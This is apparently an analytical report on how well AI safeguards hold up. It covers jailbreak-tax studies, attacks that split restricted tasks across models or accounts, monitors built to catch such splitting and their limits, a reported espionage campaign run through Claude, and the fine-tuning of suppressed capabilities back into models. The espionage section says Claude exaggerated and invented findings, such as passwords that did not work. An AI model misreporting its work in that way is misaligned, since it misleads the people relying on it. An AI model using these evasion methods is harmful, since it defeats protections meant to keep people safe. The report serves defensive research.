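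Even a fair and careful test may miss a rare success. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task once in 200 tries. A tester who runs it 20 times has a 90% chance of seeing only failures. A user who makes 1,000 independent tries and can recognise a success has a 99% chance of getting at least one. Anthropic used about a thousand runs to search OpenBSD, so this many tries is realistic for a well-funded attacker, at least on tasks where each try is cheap.

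Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, which means applying protective measures before a model reaches the level testers consider dangerous. Its width depends on how much a better scaffold or a larger budget could raise the model's score. In the scaffold experiments, the gain varied widely between tasks, from about 1 point for GLM-5.3 on programming to more than 25 for GPT-5.5 on puzzle games. A buffer of fixed width would therefore restrict some harmless models and release some dangerous ones. Testers could estimate the width needed for each task by increasing the number of attempts and improving the scaffold until the score stops rising, although an untried scaffold might still raise it further.

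## Whether a jailbroken model keeps its ability

Getting past a model's safeguards only helps an attacker if the model then answers well. Many jailbreaks wrap the request in a long fiction or put it in code, and the model may answer these worse than it would answer a plain question. If the loss is large, even a successful jailbreak yields much less than the restricted capability and still takes effort to find, but if the loss is small, a user who gets past Fable's filters has nearly all of Mythos's capability.

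### How to measure the loss

Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. It is the share of a model's normal score that disappears when someone uses the model through a jailbreak:

jailbreak tax = (normal score − jailbroken score) ÷ normal score

Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right, but only 60 when jailbroken. The drop is 20 percentage points, and the tax is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. A weaker model that fell from 40 to 20 would lose the same number of points, but its tax would be 50%.

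Real harmful requests are poorly suited to testing whether a jailbroken model keeps its ability. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and nobody should try them out. The test also needs a baseline score from a version of the model without safeguards, which few outsiders have.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. The team, from ETH Zurich and the University of Pennsylvania, tested other developers' models. It instructed some models to refuse all questions on biology or maths, and retrained others to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reworded school maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so as to trigger the refusals that Anthropic had already trained in. A strange subject might cause mistakes on its own, so the team also reworded the problems to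 be about subjects such as unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those that the model could solve in this harmless form.

The team then tried eight jailbreaks and compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy before it was made to refuse. They counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so failed jailbreaks were not counted as wrong answers.

### What older models lost

Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, normally solved 94% of the school maths problems. The most damaging jailbreak cut that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%, while other jailbreaks barely reduced it. Simply telling the model to disregard the instruction to refuse did not reduce it either, so the model still had the ability and the jailbreak itself was causing the mistakes.

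Some of these mistakes were ordinary reasoning errors. In one problem, about the pay of a drug courier, the jailbroken model divided 20 shipments wrongly between the courier's pay rates and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. The model had solved the same problem correctly when the cargo was harmless.

A jailbreak's success rate did not predict the quality of the answers. Two of the attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but the model lost up to 26% of its accuracy under jailbreaks in that test. Nikolić and colleagues also found that the loss was about as large for the version of Llama with 405 billion parameters as for those with 8 and 70 billion. Harder problems did not lead to larger losses either, and some attacks reduced accuracy proportionally more on school maths than on competition maths.

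Anthropic measured similar losses in a stronger model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to test two types of jailbreak that had beaten an earlier version of the company's filters. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, but only 49% with one jailbreak and 32.3% with the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the second jailbreak left the model little better than chance. The results worried the researchers more than they reassured them, because the difference between the two jailbreaks suggested that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

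### What newer models lose

In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the loss of ability from jailbreaking, known as the jailbreak tax, shrinks as models improve. All four researchers work at Anthropic, which had relied on the jailbreak tax in its own safety arguments and so had little reason to want this result.

The researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked working safeguards through Anthropic's bug bounty or the British and American government testing institutes. The researchers used five sets of multiple-choice questions on biology and other science. The questions were harmless, so the models had no reason to refuse them and the researchers could score the answers with and without a jailbreak. They asked each question in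 ten ways and kept the best-scoring way for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would. They chose the score without a jailbreak in the same way.

The average tax was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when it could reason at maximum length before answering. Averages calculated from the published scores are about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Opus 4.5. The table compares Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.6. Its second column shows how many points models without a jailbreak gained on average by reasoning before answering, which is a rough measure of how much reasoning a test requires.

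| Test | Gain from reasoning | Haiku 4.5, normal → jailbroken | Tax | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, normal → jailbroken | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biosecurity knowledge) | 1.1 | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 6.8 | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| VCT (virology, text only) | 7.5 | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
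| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 17.2 | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 24.7 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |

Nearly two thirds of Opus 4.6's remaining loss comes from CloningScenarios. On the other four tests its average tax is only about 3.5%.

Stronger models lose less of their ability when jailbroken, partly because they are better at decoding requests. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 encoded the request in some way, so the model had to decode it before answering. Haiku 4.5 often failed to do this and was in effect answering a question it couldn't read, while Opus 4.5 could decode several of the same messages. When jailbreaks didn't encode the request, every model above Haiku mostly lost less than 10%.

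Zhu and colleagues also found that reasoning suffered more than recall. Across all the models, the average tax was 12.0% on WMDP, where answers depend almost entirely on knowledge, and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning helps most. They suggest that coping with the jailbreak uses up some of the capacity a model needs for multi-step reasoning, but they did not test this. They call the pattern suggestive because it rests on only five tests, which also differ in subject and length.

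The length of the message could instead explain the lost accuracy. Jailbreaks that added more text to the request lowered accuracy more, both among those that used a code and among those that did not. The CloningScenarios questions are already long, and the typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to them, compared with about 2,200 on GPQA Diamond. At maximum thinking, Opus 4.6, the strongest model, lost only 6% on GPQA Diamond, the test that needs the most reasoning, but 25% on CloningScenarios. The length of the disguised message may therefore have hurt its accuracy more than the difficulty of the question did.

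The strongest automated attack in the study got nearly all its test requests past Anthropic's filters of the time and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking by only about 2%.

### Why the two studies disagree

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models did not keep more of their ability after a jailbreak, while Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models kept much more. One possible reason is that the two sets of models barely overlap in capability. Both teams used biosecurity questions from WMDP. Without a jailbreak, the largest Llama model scored 82.8% on them, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the Anthropic study, scored 82.2%. The jailbreak tax may therefore stay high until models reach roughly this level and fall only beyond it. That would fit both sets of results, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single test that the two teams ran with different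 prompts.

The attacks also differed. The worst losses in the 2025 study came from methods in which another AI model rewrites the request until it gets an answer. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question itself, but if it changed or dropped something anyway, even a very capable target model could not recover what was lost. Zhu and colleagues tested only attacks that applied fixed templates, from which a capable enough model could recover the original question.

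Trying ten ways of asking also raised the scores. The researchers estimate that using the same one throughout would have lowered most of the jailbroken models' scores by several percentage points. Attackers can try different ways of asking, so the higher scores are probably more realistic.

Neither team ran the same attacks on both generations of models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the models. Even an older model's performance can depend heavily on the choice of attack. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), for example, describes a jailbreak that slightly improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 20 harmless chemistry tasks.

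### From exam questions to long projects

The average tax of 7.7% was measured on harmless multiple-choice questions, and Zhu and colleagues assume that it carries over to harmful requests. It may understate the damage to real work, because multiple-choice tests give credit for lucky guesses, which hides part of the loss. On WMDP, which offers four options per question, Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a loss of 33%. Its lead over the 25% expected from guessing fell from 57.2 points to 30.1, a loss of 47%. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the same correction raises the loss only from about 2% to 3%, so it makes the advantage of stronger models larger.

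The tax also measures the loss of correct answers, but a person relying on the model may care more about the number of wrong ones. On GPQA Diamond, the jailbreaks raised Opus 4.6's error rate by about two thirds, from 7.6% to 12.7%, although the tax was only 6%. On CloningScenarios, the error rate rose from 3% to nearly 27%. An expert would catch many of these errors, but a novice who followed a faulty laboratory protocol might lose weeks before noticing the problem.

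Most of the 28 jailbreaks could not get past Anthropic's filters at the time, so the average includes many attacks that would have produced no harmful answer. Among the few that often got through, the loss ranged from under 5% to about a third. A well-equipped attacker would choose the one with the smallest loss and so get more from the model than the average suggests, while someone who knew only one of the cruder methods would get less.

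Jailbreaks may reduce a model's ability more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues had a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards work as an agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks, searching the web and handing parts of the work to copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks lowered the score by 40% on average, compared with 8–15% for Opus 4.6 on the question sets. One lowered it by 1.7% and another by 75.6%.

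A small loss at each step could produce a large one over a whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and a jailbreak lowers the model's success rate at each step from 95% to 90%. Its chance of finishing the task then falls from 60% (0.95¹⁰) to 35% (0.90¹⁰). A relative drop of about 5% at each step becomes a relative drop of 42% over the whole task, close to what the experiment found. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody measured the agents' success step by step.

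The 40% figure could be too high or too low. Without further instructions, the agents decoded their task once and then worked in plain language, which an outside monitor would have noticed. The researchers told them to keep their work in code throughout, but the agents did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of their turns, depending on the jailbreak. Full disguise might have reduced their ability more. However, the researchers had adapted jailbreaks meant for single questions, and one designed for agents might reduce ability less. Nikolić and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, AgentHarm, on which jailbroken agents lost little ability, although it tested only one jailbreak.

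A scaffold that can check each step could recover some of the lost ability. In the ten-step example, one retry after each detected failure would raise the jailbroken model's success rate per step from 90% to 99%, and its chance of finishing all ten steps to about 90%. But each retry is another request that has to get past the filters. Neither study measured the loss on hacking tasks, where steps are easiest to check. There is good evidence that a jailbroken Opus 4.6 can still answer most biology questions, but these studies provide no evidence on how well a jailbroken Fable would build exploits.

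### Safety arguments that count on worse answers

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer may write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) made such an argument about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. It expected the risk to be even lower because such jailbreaks would probably make the model's answers worse.

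Part of the evidence came from a public contest with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic scored each answer by how many important details it contained, and compared successful jailbroken answers with those of a model without safeguards. The jailbroken answers scored about 31% lower in total, although they scored higher on one question. Much of this gap may exist because contestants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, rather than because the jailbreaks made the model less capable. Most of the average scores are only just above that mark.

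A small trial with people offers more direct evidence. Anthropic gave 24 people with a scientific or technical background, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The people with the jailbreak did no better than those with only the internet, even though they got an extra day because of technical problems. The people with the model without safeguards did significantly better than both. With such small groups, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would perform as badly.

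Anthropic repeated the argument more cautiously in a February 2026 risk report. It said that many jailbreaks appeared to make the model worse, often much worse, but now added that it had done only limited testing. Three months later, Zhu and colleagues advised developers not to rely on this loss of ability in safety cases for their most capable models. They argue that a developer could still claim some protection from it, but only after measuring it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

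Whether a jailbreak tax protects anyone depends on what the attacker could use instead. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored 92.4% without a jailbreak, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.2%. If an attacker already had an unguarded model as good as Sonnet 4.5, jailbreaking Opus 4.6 would be pointless only if the tax were above about 20% (1 − 74.2 ÷ 92.4). The measured tax averaged 6%, and the jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat the normal Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests.

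The same reasoning applies when the alternative is the internet. In another trial that Anthropic summarised in February, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% with an unguarded Claude Opus 4, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. A jailbreak would have to cut the first group's score by about 60% to erase that advantage, and a 40% cut would still leave it at about 38%. This estimate is rough, because people's plans do not get worse in strict proportion to a model's answers, and every participant using the unguarded model still made critical mistakes. But it suggests that a model could lose as much ability as in the agent experiment and still provide a dangerous amount of help.

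Developers also consider the quality of answers when they count jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues explain that in Anthropic's tests of its newer filters, an answer counted as harmful only if it contained at least half as much of the important detail as an unguarded model's answer. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks used for hacking gives a lower score to one whose output is so unreliable that an expert has to sort the good results from the bad. It makes sense to discount jailbreaks that produce nonsense, but half the detail in a strong new model's answer may be more than an older model could provide in full. A developer that keeps the threshold at half will therefore tolerate increasingly dangerous answers as its models improve, unless it also checks them against a fixed standard.

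## Whether harmless-looking requests can add up to a restricted task

Decomposition splits a restricted task into requests that each look harmless, so the user never has to get a forbidden request past the model's safeguards, as a jailbreak does. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, illustrate this with a robotics project. Someone could ask about battery chemistry in one conversation, motor torque in another and sensor calibration in a third. Nobody who read only one of these conversations would know the answers were for the same robot.

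If the robot were forbidden, a filter that checked each conversation separately would have to either block ordinary questions about batteries or let the project through. Analyzing each question better wouldn't help, because the question about batteries is ordinary. The purpose shows only when someone combines the answers, which can happen on the user's own computer.

### Combining a capable model with a compliant one

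*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that developers miss this danger when they test models one at a time. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A leading model will do the difficult part, and a weaker model with poor safeguards will do the easy part, so a person with access to both can finish a task that neither model would complete alone.

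In their main test, the researchers asked for 300 programs that each contained a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus refused and scored zero. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, usually complied but succeeded at most about 3% of the time. Used together, the two models succeeded 43% of the time. When the researchers split the task but gave every part to the same model, neither model did better than about 3%, so the gain came from combining the models and not from splitting the task alone.

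The results depended heavily on which weaker model was used. With help from Opus, the smaller Llama 2 13B reached a success rate of only 4%, while Mixtral 8x7B, which managed 25% alone, reached 31%. GPT-4 judged whether the programs worked, without a check by security experts, so the exact rates are uncertain. But a few wrong judgements could not explain a jump from 3% to 43%. Even a model trained to refuse every harmful request could therefore supply the part an attacker lacks. Jones and colleagues recommend testing models in combination, and repeating the tests when other companies release new models.

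### What later benchmarks measured

A test of whether a guarded model helps with restricted tasks needs questions that the guarded model refuses and that a weak, unguarded model cannot answer. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) generated 4,800 candidate questions for *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* and kept only 50 in biology. GPT-5 got 1.3% of these right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The score rose to between 45% and 51% when a small open-weight model split the questions into smaller ones for GPT-5 and used its replies to choose an answer. The best conventional jailbreak reached only 19%.

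The rise from 1.3% overstates what the attacker gained. The questions were multiple choice and a refusal counted as a wrong answer, so random guessing would have scored higher than GPT-5 did when asked directly. The small model alone scored close to chance, which would be about 25% if each question had four options, so GPT-5's help added about 25 percentage points, not 50. Splitting also had less of an advantage on models that refused less. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65% of the questions correctly when asked directly, 82% with splitting and 89% with the best jailbreak.

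DecompBench, from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026), tests agents, which carry out actions as well as answer questions. It contains 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated company, such as tampering with audit records or invoices. GPT-4o split the tasks into an average of six parts each. The agent received each part in a fresh conversation, with no memory of the others, but its earlier changes to the company's files and databases remained. Most of the success checks were automatic and tested for specific changes to those files and databases.

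| Agent | Refused the whole task | Completed the whole task | Refused at least one part | Completed the split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 88–96% | At most 2.8% | 5.5–16.6% | 43–68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 16% | 2% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed | 0% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Three safety classifiers rated about 97% of the parts harmless. A human reviewer who checked 150 parts agreed with each classifier at least 94% of the time. The classifiers were therefore not missing harm that a careful person would have caught by looking at each part on its own.

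These results show that splitting a task can avoid refusals, but they provide less evidence about whether it gives users restricted capabilities. The agents already had access to the company's systems, and changing an invoice takes much less skill than building a browser exploit. The unguarded comparison model was also small and old. One of the six agents in the first row, GLM-5.3, is an open-weight model, so a user could try to remove its refusals and give it the whole task.

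Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests may yield more useful help as models improve. Liao and colleagues split 600 harmful aims using the same procedure and changed only the model that answered the parts. In both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, AI judges usually found the larger models' combined answers more useful. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the parts outright and partly refused another 19%, but its combined answers still compared well with those of other models. A model can add a warning or leave something out and still provide the piece that the user needs.

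### Monitoring several requests together

The obvious defence is to examine a user's requests together. Brown and colleagues measured how much this helps using AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.50. A standard safety classifier that looked at one request at a time scored 0.60 on split tasks, and training it on examples of the same attack raised its score to 0.76.

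The researchers then kept a list of up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge the list as a whole. The score rose to 0.79 with the same small classifier and to 0.86 with a larger model. Keeping the most suspicious requests instead of the latest ones made it harder for an attacker to push evidence off the list by sending harmless questions. These harmless questions still caused many more false alarms in every detector the team tested. The method also requires the company to know which requests come from the same user.

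Davis Brown later led a second team that dropped that requirement. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) first built an attack that spread its work over many accounts. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, planned the work and assigned narrow jobs to GPT-5.2 agents without giving them the overall aim. On a set of difficult hacking exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone but 37–40% when it directed the GPT-5.2 agents. A standard monitor that read one agent's conversation at a time caught about 20% of these attacks, compared with nearly all attacks that split the task within a single conversation, at similar false-alarm rates.

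The team's own monitor gives every request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from all accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model checks them together to determine whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of traffic doesn't wait for this last step, so the monitor hardly slows the service for most users.

The monitor helped, but its advantage shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for the standard monitor, both at a false-alarm rate of 1.47%. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, that rate would mean refusing about 400 harmless ones. Six testers also spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. Their work led to improvements and showed that the monitor could also catch ordinary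 jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt across accounts.

Brown and colleagues conclude that the monitor helps catch split attacks but doesn't solve the problem. Their catch rate counts an attack as caught if the monitor blocks even one of its requests, but an attacker with spare accounts could resend the blocked request from another one.

### When accounts cannot be linked

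Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, worked out how much any monitor can achieve against such an attacker. They built 91 programming tasks that commercial models refused as a whole but whose 365 parts a model would supply separately. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. The results depended on what the monitor knew about who was collecting the answers:

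| What the monitor tracks | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests for the same parts that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Which answers reach the same person, even through different accounts | 0% | 0% |
| Which parts each account has received, when the attacker uses a new account every time | 100% | 0% |
| Which parts anyone at all has received | 0% | 22.34% |

A monitor that can link requests to the person collecting the answers can allow them until that person asks for the last missing part, then block only that request. A monitor that tracks accounts separately can't detect the attack, because the attacker requests each part from a different account. The monitor in the last row treats all users as one person. It stops every attack, but it also blocks people who request one part for ordinary work after strangers have requested the others.

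A simple case shows why a cleverer monitor can't avoid this trade-off. Suppose that each of the 365 parts attracts two indistinguishable requests, one from an attacker and one from an ordinary user. To stop all 91 tasks, the monitor has to withhold one part of each task, which means blocking both requests for that part. It therefore blocks 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or 24.9%.

The monitor could do this only some of the time. If it blocked these parts in half of all attacks, half the attacks would succeed and it would block about 12.5% of the harmless requests. In general, when the attacker tries each part once, the lowest success rate the monitor can guarantee across all tasks is

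attack success = 1 − B ÷ D

where B is the number of harmless requests it blocks and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. If the company allowed it to block only 1% of the harmless requests, B would be 3.65 and D would be 91, so 96% of attacks would succeed.

With the 11,393 real requests, the monitor could avoid some false blocks by withholding whichever part of each task ordinary users wanted least. D would then be 1,998, or 17.5% of the harmless requests. A 1% limit would allow 114 false blocks, and about 94% of attacks would still succeed. Actual monitors did slightly worse. When Sun and colleagues limited false blocks to 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones, the best monitor that stayed within both limits let 97.6% of attacks through. Their adaptation of the grouping monitor from Brown's second team blocked nothing.

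These percentages cover only harmless requests that ask for one of the parts, which may be a tiny share of all traffic. If they were one request in 1,000, blocking 22.34% of them would affect about 0.02% of all requests. A company might accept that to prevent a catastrophe, although the false blocks would fall mostly on people whose work resembles the restricted task. However, the monitor that achieved this result was given an exact list of the protected tasks and told which part each request would supply, both of which a real monitor would have to infer.

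The monitor does better if ordinary users keep the same accounts while attackers always use new ones, because it can then be stricter with new accounts. In the most favourable case, it could stop every attack that tries each part once while blocking about 0.8% of harmless requests. Retries remove most of this advantage. If the monitor could block at most 1% of harmless requests, 37% of attacks would succeed when the attacker could try each part twice, and 92% when they could try 16 times. The monitor has to keep blocking the repeated requests, and blocked retries from harmless users also count towards the limit. If the company counted only harmless users who never got an answer, retries would not make the trade-off worse.

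Attackers can also learn from which requests get through. In another experiment, a simple program was given only the pass or fail result of each request. It learned which kinds of wording and account worked best, and raised the success rate from 47% to 99%.

The tasks and traffic were artificial, so the results don't show how often such attacks happen or how many accounts a real attacker could keep unlinked. But they indicate that interpreting requests better can't replace information about who is sending them. Sun and colleagues suggest getting that information from payment records or reliable identity checks, or making it expensive to create new accounts and try repeatedly.

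### What the attacker has to supply

Someone has to divide the task into parts that a model will answer and that together are enough to complete it, then join the answers and notice if anything is missing or wrong. In most of these experiments, an AI model did this work, so the attacker doesn't always need to be an expert. But the plans often failed even without a monitor. Sun and colleagues discarded 229 of 491 suitable tasks because one of the parts did not work or the parts did not fit together. They tried each part only once, so an attacker who kept trying could probably have completed some of these tasks.

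Errors can build up over several parts, as in the earlier five-step example. If a DecompBench task has six parts that must all succeed, a completion rate of 43–68% implies that the agent gets each part right about 87–94% of the time. However, tasks with more parts were not consistently harder. For each of the seven agents, at least two thirds of the failures on split tasks came from mistakes rather than refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than the less capable GPT-5-mini, and Opus 5 completed fewer than the less capable Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking.

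Splitting a question can also make the answer worse. Brown and colleagues found in a 2025 test that when a model was willing to answer the whole question, asking directly gave better results than splitting it. This loss in quality is similar to the jailbreak tax, but nobody has measured how large it is on the most difficult restricted tasks.

That drawback is probably greater in biology than the test suggests. The small model only had to choose between listed answers, while someone planning laboratory work would have to assemble a whole procedure and spot any missing step. Hacking results are easier to check, but in some hacking tasks, most of the difficulty may lie in one step that looks suspicious even by itself, such as turning a browser crash into control of the program. Splitting up the rest of the task would not help with that step. None of these studies tested Fable or required exploits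 as difficult as those in ExploitBench.

The ability to organise AI work now seems to matter more to attackers than technical knowledge. Anthropic found that among 832 accounts it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, this ability, not technical skill, separated the most dangerous users from the rest. The sample excludes anyone Anthropic failed to catch, who may have been better at both.

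### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented real case. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and it believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs for separate copies of Claude, and each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also pretended to work for security companies testing their clients' defences. Anthropic's account does not show how much the decomposition and the false story each contributed.

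Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. At the campaign's peak, the software made thousands of requests, at several per second, which Anthropic cites as evidence that Claude was working largely by itself. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. The group avoided detection long enough to launch its attacks, but its sustained activity eventually exposed it.

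The group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools and did little advanced exploit development. The campaign is therefore good evidence that splitting up a task and deceiving a guarded model can get it to help with a large attack, but weak evidence that these methods can get it to develop the hardest exploits.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every kind of attacker it investigated has since adopted this way of working. It also describes other cases in which single requests revealed little. A Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods with military uses through other countries, and each request for a quote or a supplier seemed ordinary. A platform for life scientists combined models, much as Jones and colleagues had warned, by using a competitor's more permissive model for biology requests that Claude would refuse.

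The same cases show that an account doesn't always correspond to one person. After Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, its operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. Another account belonged to a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A monitor that tracked each account separately would lose track of the platform's operator with each new identity, and would treat the reseller's customers as one person.

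## Whether a capability removed in training can be restored

Jailbreaks and decomposition only work if the attacker can reach some model that has the capability. Developers try to prevent this by removing the capability in training, but whether users can restore it depends on what the removal did to the weights. An ordinary test gives the same low score whether the capability is suppressed (still in the weights but not shown) or absent (never learned).

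### Telling a suppressed skill from an absent one

One way to tell whether training removed a skill or only suppressed it is to retrain the model on a few examples. If the model regains the skill from too few examples to teach it from scratch, the skill was probably still there.

*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that lost most of a harmless capability, calling outside tools, during training. The model, Goedel-Prover-V2, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof. Its developers, at least one of whom also worked on this study, made it by training a general model, Qwen3-32B, on 1.8 million mathematical examples. On a standard test, Qwen3-32B called tools correctly 89.4% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Goedel-Prover-V2. On Lean problems, Goedel-Prover-V2 made no valid tool calls, even when explicitly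 instructed to use a tool.

Chung and colleagues then trained the model on 100 examples of searching a library of theorems, picked for quality from a pool of 18,000 and repeated 128 times. Its score on the standard test rose to 83.8%, compared with 80.2% after training on the whole pool. The examples used one tool and one format, while the test covered weather services, databases and file systems in a different format. A model learning to use tools from scratch should have done better with more examples and struggled with unfamiliar tools. They conclude that the mathematical training had suppressed the skill without erasing it.

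The recovery was only partial. When none of the available tools suited the request, Qwen3-32B correctly called none of them 80% of the time, but the retrained model did so only 21.7% of the time. All 100 of its retraining examples included a search, so it learned to call a tool whenever it could.

A capable model can sometimes learn a new skill from a few examples, so fast recovery doesn't prove suppression either. The study didn't give the same 100 examples to a similar model that had never used tools, which would have been a stricter test. The success with unfamiliar tools still makes suppression the likelier explanation.

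### Skills hidden on purpose

Researchers can also hide a skill deliberately, so that they know it is there. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes how to do this. The researchers collect answers to the same problems from a weak model and a strong one, then train a third model to give the strong answers when the request contains a password and the weak answers when it doesn't. Anyone who tests the third model without the password therefore sees only the weak model's level of skill.

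Users who can only write prompts will find it harder to get good answers from a password-locked model than from one that refuses, because the locked model already complies but answers poorly, leaving no refusal for a jailbreak to overcome. In addition, 80% of the training requests paired with weak answers contained a wrong password, which teaches the model to keep answering poorly when a user guesses wrong.

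Further training is a more direct way to restore a capability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews this study and later ones, including *The Elicitation Game* (2025). It reports that training on a few examples is particularly effective at bringing out hidden skills, and that the best defenses against such training had withstood only dozens or hundreds of examples. Goedel-Prover fits this pattern, since training on 100 examples achieved a great deal where instructions to use a tool had achieved nothing.

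Suppression therefore protects a closed model much better than an open-weight one, because customers can't retrain a closed model without the developer's permission. Anthropic reportedly reduced Claude Opus 4.7's hacking skills on purpose. Extra prompting on ExploitBench recovered very little, which could mean the skills were suppressed or missing. Only Anthropic can try retraining the model to find out.

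### Leaving the material out

A model that was never trained on a subject may have no knowledge of it to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and EleutherAI, which releases open models and so has an interest in showing that they can be made safer.

The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, about 8–9% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

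The filtered models scored no better than chance on biosecurity questions when they had to rate each answer separately. They did better on multiple-choice questions, but always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of that test. The team found no loss in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected by methods applied after training.

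A second experiment explains the difference. The researchers took an unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. They then trained it on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the protection quickly stopped working. The articles could hardly have taught the model biosecurity, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The filtered models learned nothing about biosecurity from the same articles. This is cleaner evidence than the tool-use study because the retraining material did not contain the skill that came back.

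A model that withstands 10,000 steps of retraining may still be vulnerable to a determined attacker. The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. If each chip rented for an illustrative $4 an hour, it would cost $136, and continuing for longer would add little. O'Brien and colleagues think the greater obstacle is getting good text to train on. The biosecurity collection they used, together with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and it was a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

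Their models were also weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would get a quarter right. A leading model has far more knowledge to remove, and may be better at inferring what the filter removed.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Discarding whole documents from the training data wastes harmless text and can miss dangerous passages in pages that are otherwise safe. Models learn even from small fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

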